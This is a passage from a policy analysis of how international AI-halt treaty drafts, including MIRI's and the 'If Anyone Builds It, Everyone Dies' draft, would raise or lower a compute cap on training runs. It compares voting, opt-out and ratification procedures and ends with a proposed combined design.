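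Other plans set no expiry date. "Plan A", a proposal summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, would let a pause continue indefinitely if researchers had not learned how to make AI systems reliably follow human intentions. MIRI's draft agreement also has unlimited duration. Under a limit like this, supporters of larger training runs have to show that it is time to allow them.

### Deadlock in year five

Suppose that after five years the 60 parties have split three ways. Thirty-two want to keep the cap at 10^24 FLOP, 23 want to raise it to 10^25, and five want no cap. Fifty-five governments want some limit, but no option has the 40 votes needed for a renewal or the 45 needed for a change. If neither larger group gives way, the treaty's default determines whether the cap continues or lapses.

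| Rule | Result of the deadlock |
|---|---|
| Sunset default, 40 votes to renew | The cap ends, as only five parties wanted |
| Automatic renewal, one objection ends it | The cap ends if any one of the five objects |
| Automatic renewal, 20 objections end it | The cap stays at 10^24 unless at least 15 of the 23 join the five |
| Standing limit, 45 votes to change it | The cap stays at 10^24 |
| Majority decides on the next term, as in the NPT | The 32 can extend the cap at 10^24 |
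| Finke's plan, all must agree | The cap presumably ends, because the five can refuse an extension |

Finke does not say what happens if the parties also disagree about the extension. His agreement is meant to end after five years, so it would presumably expire. If it let a chosen group decide, the cap could continue for two more years, but the parties would then face the same choice again, with no rule for a second extension.

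Under the sunset default, the two larger groups might settle at the last moment. Both prefer either cap to none, so the group that fears expiry more has more reason to give in. The governments most worried about AI would probably be among the 32, so that group could end up accepting 10^25. The deadline would then have given the other 23 governments an increase for which they could never have found 45 votes. With a standing limit, the pressure would fall on the 23, whose laboratories would have to wait until more governments changed their minds.

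If the treaty expired, national law might still limit laboratories. A statute that set its own fixed limit would stay in force until the legislature repealed it. A statute that applied whatever limit the treaty set would have no limit left to apply, so a laboratory could start training above the old limit the next day unless legislators had written a fallback figure into the law.

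## How do existing drafts of an AI halt let the training limit be changed?

Researchers, not governments, wrote the drafts of an AI halt that have appeared since 2023. The AI convention concluded by the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, contains no training cap. The most detailed draft, from MIRI, would let the United States and China together raise the cap for every party. A closely related draft would let a majority of a 15-member council raise it.

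### The numbers in MIRI's draft

The draft's three thresholds are 10^24 FLOP for the ban, 10^22 for monitoring and 10^23 for further training of existing models. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe these as best guesses that need more study.

The cap is slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues do not expect models trained below the cap with 2025 methods to be dangerous, and they wanted a margin in case methods improve. Further training has a separate limit because developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of these are freely available, so governments cannot stop people from using them, but they could prevent large modifications. A run of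 10^22 FLOP would take 16 H100 chips about a week, so a hobbyist is unlikely to reach that threshold by accident.

Developers can speed up training by using less precise numbers, stored in eight bits instead of 16. Article II of the draft counts each operation on these numbers in full, so a laboratory could not use them to fit a larger run under the cap. But this counting rule is a technical definition, which is easier to change than the rest of the agreement.

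### How a change goes through

A change to a threshold would involve up to four steps:

1. Under Article XIII, the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert organisation, tests models that developers have trained within the limits. The results help it judge whether the thresholds need to change.
2. Under Article III, the body proposes a change through its director-general.
3. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, considers the change. Each member has a veto.
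4. If inaction poses a security risk, the director-general can change the thresholds immediately, but only for 30 days. To last longer, the change needs the Council's approval.

The text is unclear about the third step. Article III has the technical body propose changes, which suggests that they need the Council's agreement, so the old cap would stay in place if the United States and China said nothing. Articles IV and XIV instead let the body make changes itself, subject to a veto, and MIRI's summary describes the power the same way. On that reading, a higher cap could take effect if the two countries said nothing, much as under tacit acceptance, although the draft sets no deadline for a veto.

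The Executive Council can also amend the articles themselves. It must send the proposal to all parties with its reasons, but the amendment takes effect as soon as the Council's members agree. The other parties have no vote and cannot opt out, and the revision rules do not mention ratification. They may attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, but the Council can ignore their recommendations. The Council can also invite some of them to join its discussions.

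In the example treaty, the United States and China could therefore raise the cap to 10^25 FLOP even if the other 58 parties objected, and either of the two could block an increase that all 59 other parties wanted. Scher and colleagues write in their notes on the revision rules that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the text requires the support of only two. They want power over the agreement to reflect which countries lead in AI, and think a small Council can respond faster. The Council could admit more members, each with its own veto.

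The other parties would also know less. The technical body must give the American and Chinese governments all the information it receives, but it is allowed to give the rest only a summary of its tests. They might have to accept a higher cap without seeing the evidence for it.

A party that opposed the increase could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. During the notice period it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its chip-making equipment. It would lose its own AI industry while the countries it was worried about trained larger models.

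### Could the urgent power raise the cap?

The director-general's urgent power covers changes to the FLOP thresholds where "inaction poses a security risk". Scher and colleagues probably had reductions in mind, but the wording also allows increases. A director-general could argue, for example, that the parties quickly needed a stronger model to defend themselves against one trained outside the agreement. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could complete about ten training runs of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, and the models would still exist after the temporary cap expired.

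Article IV makes this less likely. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the training site and approve the run in writing. Either government could therefore stop laboratories everywhere from using a higher cap, whether temporary or permanent. The other parties have no such power, so the loose wording matters most to them. Drafters could fix the wording by letting the director-general lower the thresholds but not raise them.

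### Does consensus protect the cap?

Scher and colleagues call their agreement "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds" because the Executive Council can relax them only by consensus. The consensus rule is a good defence when the pressure falls on one government. If American laboratories persuaded a new president to seek a higher cap, China could refuse. The agreement has no end date, so the United States could not wait for the cap to expire.

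Consensus gives much less protection when both governments want larger models. They lead the world in AI and would probably gain the most from an increase. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. But the revision rules don't include these conditions, so the Council could raise the cap without finding that they had been met.

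A Council member that cannot get the other's consent can also threaten to withdraw. The draft tries to deter withdrawal by making the departing state give up its chips, and by allowing sanctions, cyberattacks or military strikes if it then tries to build superintelligence. These threats would be less credible against the United States or China than against a smaller country.

Laboratories could sometimes exceed the cap without any change to it. The technical body may exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the director-general considers safe, subject to a veto by either Council member. These exemptions can cover runs above 10^24 FLOP. A party that discovers a run over the cap must halt and report it, but the technical body can then allow it to resume.

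Better training methods can also weaken a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years, a model trained under a cap of 10^24 could be as capable as one trained under a cap of 10^25 at the start. The draft restricts AI research to slow this progress, but the restrictions may not succeed.

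If the director-general lowered the cap in response, a single veto could restore the old one after 30 days. The government that wanted the lower cap could still tell its inspectors to refuse every run above it. The other government could retaliate by refusing all runs that needed its approval. A deadlock in the Council might therefore stop all training above 10^22 FLOP, a much tighter limit than either side had proposed.

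### A council of 15 without vetoes

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, contains a similar treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It has the same three thresholds but a different Executive Council. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, the parties elect ten more members, and no member has a veto. The technical staff propose a new threshold through their director-general. If the Council cannot reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting decides.

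If all 15 members voted, eight could raise the cap for every party. The Council can meet with only ten members present, so six votes could be enough at a poorly attended meeting. The United States and China would probably find this hard to accept, because the same majority could lower the cap against their wishes.

Under this draft, an exemption for one kind of training is harder to get than a higher cap for everybody. An exemption needs ten votes, which is two-thirds of the Council. A government with eight or nine supporters would therefore have a reason to ask for a general increase instead. If the director-general refused to propose one, the supporters would need ten votes to appoint somebody else.

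The articles of the book's draft are much harder to amend. A third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must accept it. If the Council recommends the amendment, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Any one of the 15 opponents in the example treaty could therefore defeat an amendment, but an opponent could help to block a higher cap only if it sat on the Council.

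Governments would then have a strong reason to argue about what counts as an amendment. Finke points out that raising a cap far enough is equivalent to ending the agreement. Opponents of raising the cap to 10^30 FLOP could say that this changed the purpose of the article and so required every party's consent. Under MIRI's draft, this argument would make little difference because the United States and China control both procedures.

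Raising the cap in the book's draft could also create a gap in reporting. The draft requires parties to report training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. If the Council raised the cap to 10^25 without changing that clause, runs between 10^24 and 10^25 would be legal and nobody would have to report them. Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a report on every run above 10^22.

### Other proposals

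*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) also starts with a cap of 10^24 FLOP and requires safeguards above 10^21. It defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, although developers mostly train models with smaller number formats. The parties would have to agree on a conversion to know exactly what the cap allowed.

The parties would review the cap at least once a year, but the treaty has no voting rule for changing it. After joining, governments would negotiate the creation of an international agency with the power to adjust the cap. The agency could lift the cap if it had compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. This test is stricter than the one either later draft sets for a new threshold, but the treaty leaves open who would judge the evidence and whether a party could block the decision. Until the agency existed,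 raising the cap would probably require an ordinary amendment, which under the Vienna Convention's default rule would bind only the parties that ratified it.

*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a treaty that would require strict oversight of training runs above a threshold instead of banning them. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Raising the threshold would exempt some runs from oversight, but it would not make a prohibited run legal.

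Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) republished their proposal under the same title in conference proceedings that July. Finke's plan for a five-year halt, also from 2026, is not written as treaty articles.

The table compares the rules for raising the cap, and for amendments where a draft treats them separately.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can block | When the change binds | National approval |
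|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues: new threshold | Technical body, subject to the Executive Council | The United States or China | No delay specified; urgent changes apply at once for 30 days | Not in the revision rules |
| Scher and colleagues: amendment | Executive Council | The United States or China | When the Council agrees | Not in the revision rules |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: new threshold | Technical staff, with a majority of the Council | Eight Council members, if all 15 vote | No delay specified; urgent changes apply at once for 30 days | Not in the revision rules |
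| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: amendment | All parties | Any party | When all accept, or after 90 days without a rejection if the Council recommends it | Uses the word "ratified" but describes no national procedure |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | A future agency | Not specified | Not specified | Required to join, but not mentioned for changes |
| Finke | The parties agree on conditions | Any party, unless a chosen group decides | When the conditions are met | Not discussed |

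Neither draft with an Executive Council gives legislatures time to act between when a new threshold is approved and when it takes effect. After an urgent reduction, a government whose law still allowed training up to the old cap could be in breach of the treaty as soon as a laboratory trained above the new one.

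## Which procedure suits raising an AI training limit?

After the vote of 1 January 2030, laboratories could be allowed to train with 10^25 FLOP that April or not until 2054, depending on the treaty's procedure. The table shows what happens if the 45 supporters win every vote, the 15 opponents opt out or decline to ratify where they can, and no supporter does either.

| Procedure | Wait | The higher cap applies from | Whom it covers |
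|---|---|---|---|
| CITES | 90 days | 1 April 2030 | The 45 |
| ICAO | 3 months or more | About 1 April 2030 | All 60, but an opponent can notify a stricter rule of its own |
| Montreal Protocol | 6 months from the depositary's notice | August to November 2030 | All 60 |
| Health regulations | 12 months from the notice | 1 January 2031 at the earliest | The 45 |
| MARPOL | At least 16 months | 1 May 2031 | The 45 |
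| Ratification at Kigali's pace | About 27 months | March 2032 | Those that have ratified, at least 20 |
| Ratification at Basel's pace | 24 years | March 2054 | Those that have ratified, at least 45 |

The date for the health regulations is optimistic, because in 2024 the Director-General's notice came three and a half months after the vote. A similar delay would move the start to April 2031. The IMO can bring a change into force in the minimum time MARPOL allows, as it did with a rule on fuel records in *Resolution MEPC.278(70)* (2016). Ratification can be quicker than the table suggests, since the Kigali Amendment reached the required 20 acceptances in 13 months and took effect only later, on the start date set in its text.

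### A fixed cap permits more every year

While governments wait for a higher cap, better training methods let developers train more capable models under the old one. If the FLOP needed for a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP on 1 May 2031, 16 months after the vote, would produce a model as capable as one that needed 4.3 times as much on the day of the vote (3 to the power of 16/12).

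Estimates of this rate differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three- to fourfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold, but its results range from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress* offers a guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of two to 200.

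The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure includes the further training that developers give a finished model, while the older threefold estimate focuses on the first, largest stage. The data are also poor, because developers often don't publish how much computation they used and models soon become too capable for the tests used to measure them. The Epoch AI post acknowledges that an earlier paper by the same author may have overstated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

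| Yearly fall in the FLOP needed | What 10^24 FLOP is worth after 16 months, at January 2030 efficiency | Time until 10^24 FLOP does the work of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 40 months |
| Threefold | 4.3 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| Sixfold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 15 months |
| Tenfold | 2.2 × 10^25 | 12 months |
| 20-fold | 5.4 × 10^25 | 9 months |

These rates come from years when training runs were growing, and a halt would probably lower them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from a few changes that help more as runs get larger. In one comparison, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Laboratories would get no further gains of this kind if they could not enlarge their runs. But these experiments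 used at most 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the example cap. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in a recent year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

Limits on research would lower the rate further. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and inspectors check the code. A single discovery outside the list could still make the calculation wrong. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

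At that rate, a 16-month wait for a higher cap would hold its supporters back less than the date suggests, since the old cap would already give them part of what they wanted. But the eventual increase would be larger than the one they voted for. A run of 10^25 FLOP in May 2031 would be equivalent to a run 43 times the size the old cap allowed on the day of the vote, and tests on models from 2029 would reveal little about the resulting model.

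If the parties had voted to cut the cap from 10^24 to 10^23, the intended tenfold reduction would have shrunk to a factor of 2.3 after 16 months at the threefold rate. At sixfold a year, laboratories could do slightly more under the new cap than they could under the old one on the day of the vote.

### Five tests

The tests of a procedure are how fast it works, whether one cap applies to everyone, what protection the losing side keeps, how well the change fits with national law, and how easily the parties can reverse it.

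| Test | Binding adjustment | Opt-out | Ratification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 7 to 10 months in practice | 3 to 16 months | Two years to decades |
| One rule for all | Yes | Only if nobody opts out | Only once everyone has ratified |
| Protection of dissenters | They can keep a stricter law at home | The same | Delay, and perhaps a legal claim to the old cap |
| Fit with national law | The treaty may change before the statute does | A slow parliament may force an opt-out | Parliament can act first |
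| Ease of reversal | Another vote restores the old cap for all | States that want the higher cap can opt out of the return | States that want the higher cap need not ratify the return |

Under a binding vote, a country that votes against a higher limit can keep a stricter law only if the treaty lets it. Article 2(11) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) expressly allows parties to take "more stringent measures" than it requires. An AI treaty should include the same provision, but like an opt-out, it would not protect the country from larger training runs abroad.

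Differences in when countries apply a new limit matter more for AI than for most treaties. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese laboratories could train under the higher cap for five months while Congress was still passing a statute, they could make up much of that lead. Ratification doesn't remove the problem, because countries ratify at different times too.

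The procedures differ most when parties want to reverse an increase. Suppose the cap has been at 10^25 for two years and 45 parties vote to return to 10^24. Under opt-out rules, the five countries with the largest laboratories could object and stay at 10^25, which would give other countries with laboratories a reason to object as well. If the return needed ratification, those five could stay at 10^25 by not ratifying. A binding vote would restore the old cap for all 60 parties, at least in law.

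### Raising and lowering the cap

Using the same procedure to raise and lower a training cap, as CITES does for its trade restrictions, would be a mistake. A late increase only postpones benefits, but by the time a late cut takes effect, laboratories will already have trained models that nobody can recall.

Fast cuts to the training limit are practical only if each party has already given a regulator the power to apply them, or has a statute that automatically lowers the domestic limit when the treaty's limit falls. Otherwise, countries whose legislatures act slowly would breach the treaty.

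A majority made up of countries without large laboratories could also abuse fast cuts, by lowering the cap to hold back the countries that have them or by threatening to do so in a trade dispute. Those with large laboratories would want a minimum level for the cap before they accepted the procedure.

### The case for each procedure

Under binding adjustment, no government can gain a lead by ratifying early or opting out of a later cut. That makes restraint easier to accept, since each government knows its rivals are under the same rule. But the 15 opponents may believe that larger runs endanger their own citizens, and this procedure lets other countries impose that danger on them within a year. Defenders of the procedure can answer that an opt-out wouldn't prevent the runs either, and that a maximum approved by every parliament limits the danger.

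An opt-out keeps reluctant governments inside the treaty. As under MARPOL, a country that rejected one change would stay bound by everything else, so it would still have to report its training runs and admit inspectors, unlike a country that withdrew. But the most likely objectors are the few countries with large laboratories, and one of them could make a cut in the limit pointless for everyone else by opting out. Drafters could require an objector to adopt measures with an equivalent effect, as the South Pacific fishing convention does. A fishing nation might close a season instead of accepting a quota, but it is hard to think of an equivalent for a limit on FLOP. An opt-out would therefore suit changes to reporting forms and inspection schedules better than changes to the limit itself.

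Ratification gives legislatures a say in a decision that could change the risks their citizens face, and it keeps the existing cap in place while they deliberate. But governments with little at stake can hold up the change for years, as they did with the Doha Amendment, and ratification would delay lowering the cap as much as raising it. Supporters of ratification can reply that the treaty should require it only for large increases. Waiting would then mainly postpone benefits, and laboratories would recover some of these through better methods under the existing cap. This reply is weaker if the parties urgently need a larger model, for example to defend against one trained outside the treaty.

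### A combined design

A treaty could use binding votes for small changes and keep ratification for large ones. The figures in this version are illustrative:

1. The cap starts at 10^24 FLOP. By vote, the parties can set it anywhere between 10^22 and 10^25, and the result binds all 60. Any party may keep a stricter limit at home.
2. A lower cap takes effect 30 days after the vote.
3. A higher cap takes effect 18 months after the vote.
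4. A cap above 10^25 needs an amendment ratified by 45 of the 60 parties. Once in force, it applies among all of them.
5. From the vote for an increase until two years after it takes effect, any 20 parties can restore the old cap by written notice.

The range extends further down than up because the parties may need cuts just to keep capability where it is. If progress is threefold a year, cutting the limit from 10^24 to 10^22 would offset about four years of it. If progress is tenfold a year, the same cut would offset two years, and the parties would then have to amend the lower bound to go lower.

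The upper bound has a related weakness. A parliament that approves a maximum of 10^25 FLOP is approving a fixed amount of computation, but laboratories will learn to do more with that amount. If their efficiency triples every year, after five years they could do with 10^25 FLOP what took 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP when the parliament approved the limit. The treaty's technical staff should therefore test new models again shortly before any increase takes effect and send the results to every party. The 20 could then cancel the increase before anyone used it.

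A numerical range also leaves less room for disputes over which procedure applies, like the one over MARPOL's air pollution annex, which Ship & Bunker reported was still going on in November 2026. For example, 10^26 is clearly outside a range of 10^22 to 10^25. A change to how computation is counted could still let laboratories train more without changing the numerical limit, so a change of that kind should need ratification too.

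### If the United States refuses

If the parties restored the cap of 10^24 and the United States refused to apply it, the refusal would be lawful under an opt-out procedure. Under the combined design, the refusal would breach the treaty, but the other parties might be unable to enforce the cap against the United States.

The design gives the United States less reason to refuse a return to 10^24, because the Senate would have accepted that cap when it approved the treaty. A cut to 10^23 would be harder to accept. Drafters could give the United States and China each a veto over any cap below 10^24, but not over a return to 10^24. Both would then be more likely to join, but either could block the cuts needed to offset better algorithms.

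The United States might also reject binding votes altogether. *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that in February 2026 an American transport official warned that the IMO's future was under threat if it adopted decisions without "explicit acceptance". The article also says the US government wanted to stay in the organisation and win the argument from inside. But the IMO lets governments opt out of most technical changes, which the combined design would not allow. If Washington insisted on a veto over every change, it could block a return to the 10^24 cap when that return mattered most.

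### If the 60 parties stay divided

After a vote of 45 to 15, the opponents could not cancel the increase alone. They would need to persuade five supporters, and would have the 18-month wait and the following two years to do so. If the threshold were 15 instead of 20, they could cancel the increase the day after losing the vote. Supporters could vote for the increase again after a cancellation, but they would have to wait another 18 months for it.

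A lasting division might still stop the parties from acting. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) reports counts of 55 to 59 governments in favour of the IMO's Net-Zero Framework in May 2026, yet its opponents have kept it from being adopted. If opponents of a higher cap adjourned a meeting in this way, the old cap would continue. An adjournment before a vote to lower the cap would be more dangerous. The power to restore the old cap avoids this danger because 20 governments can use it by letter, without a meeting. A cut below the old cap would still need a vote.

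### If a laboratory has already trained the model

The treaty must specify what happens to models trained under the higher cap if the parties later restore the old one. For example, a laboratory might train a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP six months before 20 parties restore the old cap. MARPOL covers a similar case for ships. Under Article 16(6) of the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, 1973* (1973), an amendment about a ship's structure normally applies only to ships ordered after it takes effect. That exemption ends for each ship when it is scrapped, but a laboratory could copy an exempt model indefinitely and build on it.

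The parties could limit further training of the model to 10^23 FLOP, as Scher and colleagues do for models that predate their agreement. If the model were dangerous even without further training, the parties would also have to control its use, which Scher and colleagues expect would require more invasive measures.

The laboratory could also train smaller models on this model's outputs, a technique called distillation. In an early example described by Epoch AI, a smaller model kept 97% of the original's capabilities using 3% of the training compute. At that ratio, copying most of the larger model's capabilities would take 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the restored cap. The ratio may not hold for current models, but even a much worse one would let the laboratory keep part of the gain.

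The design therefore needs two additions. First, the notice from the 20 parties should immediately stop training runs above the old cap. If the restored cap took effect only after 30 days, laboratories would rush to train as many models as they could before then.

The other addition would require laboratories to keep any model trained above the old cap in monitored data centres while the parties can still restore the cap. During that time, laboratories could not publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a later vote to lower the cap could not recover the copies. If the parties restored the cap, they could restrict the model's use or shut it down. Companies would object that this makes the permission less valuable, since they could not release the model freely for up to two years.
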